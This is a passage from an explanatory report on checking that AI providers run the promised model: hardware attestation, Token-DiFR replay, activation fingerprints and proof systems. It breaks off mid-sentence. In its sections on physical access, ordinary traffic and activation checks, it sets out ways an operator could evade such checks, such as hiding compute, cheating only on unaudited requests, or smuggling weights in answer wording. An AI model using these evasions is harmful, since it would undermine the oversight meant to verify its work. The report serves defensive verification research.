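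With the protection on, Nvidia measured inference on Blackwell GPUs at up to 98% of normal speed, whereas running all the work twice would halve the speed. The 98% figure is the best case, and work that moves a lot of data between CPU and GPU slows down more.

Showing that a rack is genuine is harder than showing that its parts are. Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed this among the industry's open problems at a conference in June. Suppose one GPU in the rack has been replaced by a device that fails attestation. The operator could forward the nonce to a real Rubin GPU in another building and return that GPU's report. All 72 reports would be valid, but one would describe a GPU outside the rack. To prevent this, the reports have to show how the parts connect. Nvidia's documentation already describes an optional field that identifies the links between a GPU and its switches.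 According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the switches and network cards in the newest racks can also produce their own signed reports.

A large system also needs very few false alarms. Suppose that a sound processor wrongly fails attestation once in 10,000 checks. A data centre with 100 racks has 10,800 processors, so about one would fail wrongly in every round of checks. Hourly checks would produce about 26 false failures a day, and staff might start to ignore failures. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad signal can lead operators to condemn hardware worth millions. The group, an industry body that sets standards for security chips, argues that operators can act on failures only if nearly all of them reflect real problems.

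### Knowing what the hash stands for

Nvidia's expected values cover its own driver and firmware, and none of the items in *GPU Claims* refers to an AI model. The provider's program in the virtual machine controls whether the 16-bit or the 8-bit copy of the model is loaded. The CPU's report includes a hash of that program, but if the customer has never seen the program, the hash shows only whether it has changed since an earlier report. The Trusted Computing Group writes that a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit".

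A customer who knows the program still has to check what the hash leaves out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which repeatedly found that the measurement omitted settings that could change the program's behaviour. For the 70-billion-weight model, one such setting could make the program round the weights to 8 bits while loading them. The hashes of the program and the 140-gigabyte file on disk would still match, but the GPU would run the 8-bit model. To rule this out, the measurement has to cover the settings, and the program has to hash the weights in the form that the GPU will use.

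Apple has tried to solve the problem of unknown software by publishing it. Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs AI tasks too large for a phone. Apple adds the hash of each release to a public log, and its devices send data only to servers whose reports match an entry. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry so outside researchers can look for flaws or hidden functions.

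The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change them without leaving evidence. If Apple made a special release to spy on one user, it would have to list that release publicly, or the user's phone would refuse to connect. The log does not prevent a bad release. It may be weeks before outsiders can examine the software, and perhaps nobody will examine it closely. But if Apple expects researchers to find the evidence later, it has a good reason not to make such a release.

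In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says researchers will again be able to inspect all the published software and test it on live servers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a genuine chip that is missing from the ledger should still be rejected. Some of the assurance still comes from an ordinary audit. For the year to April 2026, Ernst & Young examined the controls on the system that sets up Apple's servers (Apple's *SOC 3*, 2026).

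Published software is usually compiled into machine instructions, which are hard for people to read. Cohere also publishes the source code and says that anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. This lets an auditor read the source and confirm that it matches the program on the server. Most software does not build so predictably, because details such as the date or the version of a tool can change the result. When a build can't be reproduced, the auditor has to trust whoever compiled the software.

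### Whether the code is correct

A customer can know which program is running without knowing whether it works as intended. The program decrypts the prompt inside the TEE, so a bug in it could leak the prompt even if the hardware's protection worked.

Engineers usually look for bugs by testing, but even a small program has too many possible inputs to try. An eight-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input. It used to be extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel.

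AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and fixed some libraries before proving them safe. A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

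Nobody needs to read all 180 million lines of the proofs that Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, because a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

These proofs fit well with attestation because they apply to compiled code, and a signed report contains a hash of compiled code. A provider could publish the program and its proof together, and the report would show that the server had loaded that program. But Claude's proofs cover libraries compiled for RISC-V processors, and AI servers use Intel, AMD or Nvidia CPUs, which have different instructions. The test programs also did one thing at a time, whereas an inference server handles many requests at once. The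 proofs may suit the GPU's firmware better, because Gu and colleagues found that the small processors that start up an H100 and protect its data are RISC-V designs. Nvidia keeps most of that firmware secret, so it would have to produce the proofs itself or give someone else access.

Somebody also has to decide what to prove, which Kleppmann expects to become the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. Proving that a program has no memory errors rules out a large class of attacks, but the program could still copy every prompt to a third party. The 70B customer would want a proof that the program uses the promised weights at 16-bit precision and sends the answer only to her. That requirement is much harder to state precisely, particularly because the program relies on an operating system and Nvidia's driver.

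### Miscalculation and undeclared work

A faulty chip can pass attestation. ByteDance's defective GPUs were real Nvidia products, and a GPU that multiplies some numbers wrongly can still hash its firmware and sign the result correctly. The check would fail only if the fault affected the firmware or the signing.

The encryption does catch errors introduced while data travels between the CPU and GPU. Each message carries a tag that depends on every bit of its contents. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the tag as a defence against tampering, but a bit flipped by accident would also produce a mismatch. The tag cannot detect a number that was already wrong when the chip encrypted it.

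Attestation also provides no information about machines that send no report. A provider could own 500 servers and attest only 50. Gloria Z points out that undeclared work can also happen on an attested server, because the operator can start a second virtual machine beside the first, and neither can see the other's work. In her example, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden share does 10¹⁷ operations a second, so in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

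Undeclared work matters little to a single customer as long as her own prompts go to the attested machine. To rule out such work, a regulator would need a report from every chip in the building, a way to know that the list of chips is complete, and software on each chip that prevents unreported programs from sharing it. The report also does not give the chip's location, although a location check can use the same keys.

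### The dispute over physical access

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated attestation on current systems. Chip makers do not regard this as a failure of their products. In *TEE.fail*, Intel (2025) responded to one such result by repeating that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones, and the boundary between the two is unclear. Some of the attacks Nvidia aims to stop also involve parts of the server that the CPU maker has to protect.

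The chip makers' case is reasonable if the customer trusts the company that runs the data center. They designed confidential computing mainly to keep out hackers, other customers and the provider's own administrators, most of whom never touch the server. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and locked cages, and they would lose a lot of business if customers learned that they had tampered with a server. Gu and colleagues add that attacks on the inside of a modern GPU are difficult and likely to destroy it.

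Physical security helps little if the operator is the suspect, because the guards work for the operator. The operator can take as long as it likes to attack the chips and can ruin some in the process. If the attack exploits a software flaw, Nvidia can usually fix the flaw, and customers can reject reports from older versions. A stolen key is worse because whoever holds it can sign a report for any software, even without the chip. Revocation works only if Nvidia learns of the theft, and an operator who steals a key from its own hardware will not report it.

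The damage one stolen key can do depends on what the verifier sees. An operator with one GPU's key can impersonate only that GPU. A regulator who collects all the reports would notice if that GPU seemed to do the work of a thousand, but a customer who sees only her own requests would not.

Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence for the 70B customer than for a party to a treaty. Her provider could halve the GPUs it needs for one model by serving the 8-bit copy, but to get past a well-designed attestation it would have to attack its own servers and keep the staff involved quiet. The saving probably wouldn't be worth that much trouble. A state that wants to train a forbidden model has far more to gain, and its security services may already have the skills to carry out such an attack.

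Buyers may not realise that the protection has this limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a company's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is much more than the chip makers themselves promise.

### Sealing the hardware

One remedy is to put the server in an enclosure that makes tampering obvious. Banks already protect their most important keys this way. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices, requires the enclosure to detect intrusion from any direction and erase the keys immediately. The protected device is typically about the size of an expansion card.

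An AI rack is much harder to seal. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, so coolant pipes and thick power cables have to pass through the enclosure. It also breaks down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, hardware problems interrupted the job about every four hours. At the same rate per GPU, a rack of 72 would have a failure about every 38 days, and a data centre with 100 racks would have nearly three a day. If technicians had to break a seal for each repair, an inspector would need to be there almost all the time. The operator could instead install spares from the start and leave broken parts in place, as Google may do in orbit.

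A weaker seal around the whole building is more practical. Aarne proposes combining the chips' signed reports with records from tamper-evident cameras and door locks, and giving outsiders access to all of them. A verifier could then see, for example, that somebody entered the room at 2.05 and a server stopped reporting at 2.10. Aarne says that many of the parts exist, but that a law or treaty cannot require them until they have common standards.

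A seal protects the hardware only from the day an inspector applies it. If the operator has already stolen the keys, the machine remains compromised after it is sealed.

### Trusting the chip's maker

A manufacturer could also deceive the verifier by building a hidden weakness into the chip or by certifying a key that belongs to no chip. The customer can do little to check, because the designs are mostly secret. Gu and colleagues tried to examine the H100's defences from outside by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which the operator's software can reach the GPU's settings. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, as they should if the GPU hides them. But 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not explained publicly what these are for. Gu and colleagues also found that the GPU left some control information unencrypted, and reported this to Nvidia.

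Open designs would make such checks easier. OpenTitan, a security chip whose design anyone can read, is already in some Chromebooks. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is an open design for the part of a larger chip that checks firmware and signs reports. The rest of the GPU's design can remain secret, but the verifier then has to trust that nothing in it interferes with the open part.

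Even if a chip's design is open, the factory may not have followed it. To check, a verifier could take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design under a microscope. As in radiation testing, this destroys the samples, so the verifier can only infer whether the remaining chips match. If one chip in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 22 would have about a 20% chance of including an altered one, and the verifier would need a sample of 299 for a 95% chance. Destroying that many AI accelerators would be expensive, but the same test on small, separate security chips would cost much less.

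Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of a TEE to accept, because the manufacturer creates them and could keep copies. A chip can instead derive its key from tiny random differences in its own silicon, so the factory never needs to handle it. The manufacturer could still certify a false key, but an inspector could prevent this by recording each chip's public key during installation and rejecting all others later. Apple's hardware ledger works on a similar principle.

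### More than one root of trust

A verifier can also require signatures from chips made by different companies. A root of trust is the key or component that everything else depends on. In Google's data centres, Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. If each of two vendors had a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.01%.

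As with voting computers, the failures may have a common cause. Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so signatures from two of them protect the user against a problem at one company but much less against an order from the US government. China would have little reason to accept either signature as proof of what an American data centre was doing. An agreement between the two countries could require two security chips, one from each country, to sign every report.

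It also matters whether the operator makes the chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly design their own, which removes the separation between the company that vouches for the hardware and the company that runs it. A second root of trust from another company would be more useful, for example, on a TPU that Google rents out in its own data centre than on a rented Nvidia GPU.

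Extra roots of trust do not solve the problem of physical access. Both chips are in the operator's building, and an operator who can attack one undisturbed can probably attack the other. Rival states would still need seals or inspectors, so some designs for monitoring data centres try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust.

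## Checking a provider's answers by running the model again

A customer of an open model can check the provider's answers without trusting the provider's chips, by comparing them with the output of a reference copy that she trusts. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made this comparison for the many other companies that serve its open model Kimi K2. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that some of these vendors' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference.

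### What the Kimi K2 comparison measured

A tool call is a structured message in which a model asks another program to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and to Moonshot's own service, then compares which requests led to a tool call. Precision, P, is the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made. Recall, R, is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the vendor also made. The similarity score combines the two:

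F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's output is partly random, so even a perfect vendor would score below 100%. When Moonshot repeatedly tested its own service, two versions of the model, K2 0905 and K2 Thinking, averaged 84% and 76%. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73% respectively. The 61–72% scores come from an earlier round, so they aren't directly comparable with these limits, but they were probably less bad than they look.

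In the round of 15 November 2025, most vendors passed, but two failed on each version. Nebius scored 51% on K2 0905. It made 644 tool calls to Moonshot's 1,274, and the score implies that only about 485 of them matched Moonshot's. Chutes scored 68% on K2 Thinking because it made about 1,750 calls that Moonshot did not, along with nearly all of Moonshot's 1,958. Moonshot also checks whether each call has the required format. On K2 0905, four vendors that passed the first test got the format wrong in more than a quarter of their calls.

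None of this shows that a vendor cheated, because software bugs can cause similar failures. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. At first, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls succeeded. The main cause was that the prompt lacked the final marker that marks the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the user's text instead. The software also garbled some empty messages and rejected tool calls whose labels were slightly wrong. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.6%, about what Moonshot's service scores against itself.

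Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one, which it released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, including long mathematics problems meant to expose errors that short tests miss. Running all six checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar tool for its own model. Vendors use the results in their marketing. For example, Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* advertises that its version of Kimi K2.5 matches the official service on Moonshot's tests.

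Such tests are good at finding honest mistakes but weaker against a vendor that wants to cheat, because the vendor can learn to recognise the questions. Moonshot has published half of its tool-call requests, and anyone can download the mathematics problems.

A developer can also make these mistakes on its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its model Claude in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally excluded the most probable token, so the model produced a less probable one. That bug depended on details such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

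Customers noticed the poor answers before Anthropic understood the cause, and some suspected that the company was saving money. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. A test that compares individual tokens should be much more sensitive.

### Identical requests with different answers

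The simplest such test is exact replay, in which the verifier sends the same prompt to its own copy of the model and checks that it produces the same tokens. The model's random choices can be reproduced because software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two computers with the same seed generate the same numbers. The verifier can also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

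Exact replay still fails. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the same model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing two different texts, so the answers diverge further.

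The differences come from rounding, which makes the sum depend on the order of the additions, as in ByteDance's training jobs. Thinking Machines Lab found that the answer depends on how many other customers are using the server. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times, but a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits every time.

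A server processes many requests together in a batch. The GPU does the arithmetic using small programs called kernels, which divide the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. Suppose a kernel has to add 1,000 numbers for each request. In a large batch, every core can take one request and add its 1,000 numbers in order. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into four parts of 250, add up the parts at the same time, and then combine the results. The two methods can give slightly different results, and the customer can't influence which one is used for her request.

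A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For the part of the model that looks back over earlier text, the kernel can always cut the sum into pieces of 256, so 1,000 numbers become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whether the server is busy or idle. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the kernels slowed the same work from 26 seconds to 42, although they were not yet fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another serving program, built on these kernels.

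Batch-invariant kernels make exact replay possible if the verifier has the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, but often it does not. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can significantly alter a model's answers.

### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), a replay test that tolerates rounding differences. The provider and the verifier first agree on the model, its precision, the temperature and a random seed.

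For each new token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Most serving software then adds random noise to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total:

z = score + T × g

T is the temperature and g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each candidate wins with exactly the probability the model gives it. The seed determines g, so the verifier can calculate the same noise.

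The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through its own copy of the model in one pass. This is three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at the same time. It also prevents an early difference from spreading to later tokens. If the provider's answer says "New York City" where the verifier's copy would have generated "Queens", the verifier still calculates what should follow "New York City".

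At each position, the verifier adds the noise to its own scores and finds the token it would have picked. It then subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for its own. The difference is zero if both picked the same token.

Suppose that the temperature is 1 and that the verifier calculates these invented numbers for Feynman's birthplace:

| Candidate | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
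|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.0 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| New | 4.2 | 1.05 | 5.25 |
| Brooklyn | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

The verifier would pick "Queens". If the provider picked "New", the gap is 5.30 − 5.25 = 0.05. An honest provider could easily pick "New", since a rounding difference of 0.06 in one score would reverse the order. If the provider picked "Brooklyn", the gap is 2.70, which rounding alone would almost never produce.

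These scores give "Queens" a probability of about 67%, "New" 30% and "Brooklyn" 3%. A model run honestly would sometimes pick even "Brooklyn", so a verifier without the seed could not object to any of the three.

One large gap is still weak evidence, so the verifier caps the largest gaps to keep a few outliers from dominating, then averages the gaps over many tokens. It sets the alarm threshold by running the correct model on trusted hardware and measuring how large the average gap gets. Engineers do something similar when they qualify a chip, and in both cases a threshold measured on one type of GPU may be wrong for another.

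### How well the test works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, the provider and verifier usually picked the same token over 98% of the time, though the figure fell to 97% for the largest model when the two used different GPUs. A high match rate does not prove honesty. Llama 3.1 8B's tokens still matched 76% of the time with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the rest.

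They then made deliberate changes. The most drastic was to quantise the weights, rounding them from 16 bits to 4. They measured how well they could detect each change by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random batch of tokens from the altered model gets a higher score than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from Nvidia A100 and H200 GPUs.

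| Change | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 1,000 tokens | AUC with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored context rounded to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A verifier can therefore detect a 4-bit copy from a few paragraphs of text. If it can accept false alarms in at most 1% of checks, it needs somewhat more text, perhaps 1,000 tokens.

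The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs differed so much from one another. When the verifier used an H200, an honest run on an A100 had an average gap of 0.02, as large as the gap from rounding the stored context on an H200. When the provider and verifier both used H200s and the same software, the verifier could detect even the temperature change from a few thousand tokens.

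Software caused a bigger problem. When the provider ran the correct Qwen model with a different program, from the company Hugging Face, the average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 of the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main honest group and argue that users must decide which differences they will accept. That is reasonable for a customer who can specify the software in the contract, but a regulator who accuses a provider because of such a gap may be accusing one that ran the correct model with unusual software.

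An 8-bit copy is harder to detect than a 4-bit one. Karvonen and colleagues say that Token-DiFR needs a few thousand tokens to detect the 8-bit copy, which costs about a cent at the usual price of a few dollars per million tokens. They did not test a model with 70 billion weights, and larger models may well lose less from rounding, which would make the swap harder to detect.

They also simulated a bug similar to Anthropic's, in which the software chose 1% of tokens at random from the model's few highest-scored options. The ordinary average revealed the bug quickly for Llama, but for Qwen it missed the mildest version, in which the software picked between the top two. When the verifier looked only at the rarest, largest gaps, the test detected this version too, with an AUC of 1 from 10,000 tokens. A verifier that does not know what kind of error to expect should therefore calculate several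 averages from the same data.

### Five providers of Llama

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the model.

Groq advertised the 16-bit model, and its answers were close to that model's. SiliconFlow's answers resembled those of the 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older chat template with an older system prompt, so much of their difference was probably due to formatting, as with Kimi K2 on vLLM.

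The study shows that an outsider can audit open models today at very little cost. However, it would not have caught a provider that serves the proper model only at temperature zero, a setting few ordinary customers use. To check normal traffic, the customer needs to be able to set the seed and to know how the provider's software turns it into noise. She should also choose the seed herself, because a provider that chose it could try several until the cheap model's answer happened to fit.

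### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Comparing tokens is a crude check, because two models that pick the same token may have calculated quite different scores. A provider can supply more detailed evidence by sending some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates to produce each token. Each token involves thousands of these numbers, so the provider has to compress them.

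In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. The verifier runs the model over the same text and compares its activations with the provider's record. TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models to decide whether the two match, and Karvonen and colleagues write that this threshold is too loose to detect quantisation.

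An alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the provider and verifier both know. This shrinks several thousand numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets of activations. A large distance between the provider's result and the verifier's suggests that they ran different models. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999. Activation-DiFR also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

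Neither method checks how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and send genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider has no motive to do this, since it has to run the expensive model anyway. But by their figures, running a model over finished text is three to five times as fast as generating the text. If the 8-bit copy halves the cost of generating an answer, a provider could generate with that copy, run the 16-bit model once over the result, and save between about 17% and 30%. Token-DiFR would catch this, so it makes sense to use it together with an activation check.

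### Tests that need only the text

A customer who has neither the seed nor the weights can still use statistics to compare the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. In Model Equality Testing, Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from both and test whether the two sets could come from the same source. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test ranks one answer from the provider among about 100 from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to have any rank. This test did not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

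Statistics are also easier to game. One simple test measures how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. A quantised model tends to pick slightly less probable tokens, but the provider can lower the temperature until the average looks right. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, this made the simple test perform almost at chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Text may reveal more about large models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports on a classifier that used short runs of characters in the answers. It separated the 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from the original with an AUC of 0.99, much better than the near-chance results Cai and colleagues got with text classifiers, but it was near chance on the 8-billion-weight model. The 0.99 is not yet safe to rely on, because the same classifier scored 0.37 on two versions of the large model that should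 have been indistinguishable, when it should have scored 0.5.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor asks the provider everyday questions and collects single-token answers. The auditor compares how often each answer appears with the frequencies from a service it trusts, such as the developer's own, so it does not need the model's weights. It draws new wordings for each audit so that the provider cannot prepare for them, and a few hundred tokens are enough for one audit.

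| Method | What the verifier must have | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed, sampling procedure | Small changes, if honest hardware or software varies |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, activations from the provider | Text that the model did not choose |
| TOPLOC | Weights, activations from the provider | The same, and quantisation at the standard threshold |
| Rank-based test | Token probabilities from a trusted copy, about 100 answers per prompt | 8-bit copies |
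| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from a trusted copy | Changes that leave the overall statistics alike |
| Single-token test | A trusted service to query | Cheating on requests that do not resemble the audit |

### Removing the noise

Allowing for rounding differences makes cheating harder to detect, because the deviations it causes can fall within the tolerance. In the Llama 8B tests, the 8-bit copy picked a different token about 3% of the time. If honest runs always matched exactly, one mismatch would be enough to show that something was wrong, and a 100-token answer would expose the 8-bit copy with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Because rounding makes honest runs differ too, the verifier needs thousands of tokens.

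Several projects have tried to get exact matches without slowing down every calculation. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that the batch size rarely changes a token except where the top two scores are almost tied. Its system therefore repeats only those steps with a slower, deterministic method, which came to 19% of the steps for Llama 3.1 8B. So far this works only at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates several tokens quickly, checks them with a fixed order of additions, keeps those before the first mismatch and regenerates the rest.

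*EigenAI* (2026) uses exact inference to settle disputes. A provider's answer stands unless somebody challenges it, in which case judges run the model again and look for any difference. *Vosti* (2026) goes further, describing an inference program and an attempt to prove mathematically that a request's scores depend only on the model and the text so far. Such a proof would rule out other customers' traffic as the cause of a mismatch, but a faulty chip could still cause one.

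Exact matching does not help when the model interacts with the outside world, because a web search, for example, will return different results a week later. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) records the search results and supplies them again during the replay. The verifier can then check what the model did with the results, but not whether the search took place. For steps that remain random, the verifier repeats the step several times and compares the typical difference with a limit. As the paper's title suggests, more repetitions cannot make up for a badly chosen limit.

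### Secret weights

Replay requires the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models keep secret, so customers of those models cannot run Token-DiFR themselves. The developer can use it to check other companies that host its model. Anthropic, for example, also offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. However, a check by the developer is of little use to a customer who suspects the developer itself.

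*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes running the check inside a trusted execution environment. The provider records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with their hashes. The client picks some blocks, loads them into the protected memory and recalculates them. The environment is meant to hide the weights from the client, so replay depends on the same chip makers and keys as attestation. Cryptographic proofs would avoid disclosing the weights without relying on the chip makers, but they are far slower.

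The single-token test doesn't require the model's weights either, because the auditor can use the developer's own service as the reference. The test can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's. But if the developer quietly switches its own service to an 8-bit model, the reference changes too, so the test won't detect the switch.

### Ordinary traffic and undeclared work

A provider that recognises an audit can cheat the rest of the time, just as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only during tests. Token-DiFR makes this harder because customers can check requests they have already made for their own purposes. The provider has to answer before it can know which requests will be checked.

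The provider could still cheat on a small share of requests. Suppose it sends one request in 20 to the 8-bit copy, and that detecting the copy takes 3,000 tokens when it handles every request. The average gap is then a twentieth as large. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, so the customer needs about 400 times as many, or 1.2 million. That still costs only a few dollars. But if honest GPUs differ from one another by more than this small gap, checking more tokens won't let the customer distinguish cheating from ordinary hardware differences.

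The customer also learns only about her own requests. A provider could give a known auditor better service than everyone else, unless many customers check their own traffic and compare results. Someone monitoring a whole data centre would need to sample from records of all its work.

Replay cannot detect undeclared work in general, but it limits how much secret information, such as the model's weights, someone inside the data centre could smuggle out by encoding it in the wording of the model's answers. With a fixed seed, there is nearly always only one acceptable token at each position, and typically two or three where the verifier and provider differ, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Replay would not detect a message sent out of the building through another cable.

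## Mathematical proofs that a model was run correctly

A provider can also send a mathematical proof with its answer to show that it ran the model correctly. The customer can check this proof without having the weights or trusting the chip's maker.

### Freivalds' check

These proofs build on the randomised test of a matrix multiplication from the first section, which the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose that a provider reports the same wrong product as the faulty chip in the section on silent errors, with 47 in place of 43:

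A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 47 50]

The verifier fills a column x with random zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If x = (1, 1), then Bx = (11, 15) and A(Bx) = (41, 93), but Cx = (41, 97), so C must be wrong. If x = (1, 0), the results are (19, 43) and (19, 47), which also differ. But (0, 1) and (0, 0) both multiply the wrong entry by zero, so the results match. One round therefore has a one in two chance of missing this error, and the chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

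The verifier can do better by drawing the entries of x from a larger range. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If p is about 2 billion, a single round misses an error about once in 2 billion times. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, that round takes about 200 million multiplications, while repeating the matrix multiplication takes 550 billion.

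Freivalds' check is not enough to verify that a language model was run correctly. The verifier would need every matrix, including the weights and the output of every layer. The check also covers only matrix multiplication, while the model performs other operations, such as rounding and calculating exponentials.

### Turning a model into equations

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system that solves these problems for open models. The provider first commits to the weights. It uses an error-correcting code to turn each block of weights into a list twice as long, so that changing even one weight changes more than half of the list. It then hashes the entries, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until only a few hashes are left, which it publishes. Later it can reveal any entry along with the hashes that connect it to the published ones. A verifier who checks 153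 random entries in each list is almost certain to notice a substitution.

The provider then writes the model's computation as equations. A matrix multiplication is already an equation, C = AB. For an exponential, the provider shows that each input and its output appear side by side in a public table. Rounding works in a similar way. A 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, requires about 108 billion of these table lookups.

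### The sum-check protocol

The verifier cannot check billions of equations one by one. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. The small example above is enough to show how.

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write the provider's table C as a formula:

C(i, j) = 19(1 − i)(1 − j) + 22(1 − i)j + 47i(1 − j) + 50ij

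When i and j are 0 or 1, this gives the four entries of the table, but the verifier can put in other numbers too. Suppose she randomly picks i = 2 and j = 3. The formula gives 84. If C really were A times B, the same value would come from

A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3)

where A and B are now formulas built in the same way. This sum is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, so the provider has to defend a false claim that it is 84. The wrong entry would have had no effect only if the verifier had picked i = 0 or j = 1.

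In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier does not want to add them up. She asks the provider for a formula s(k) that gives term k. The true one is

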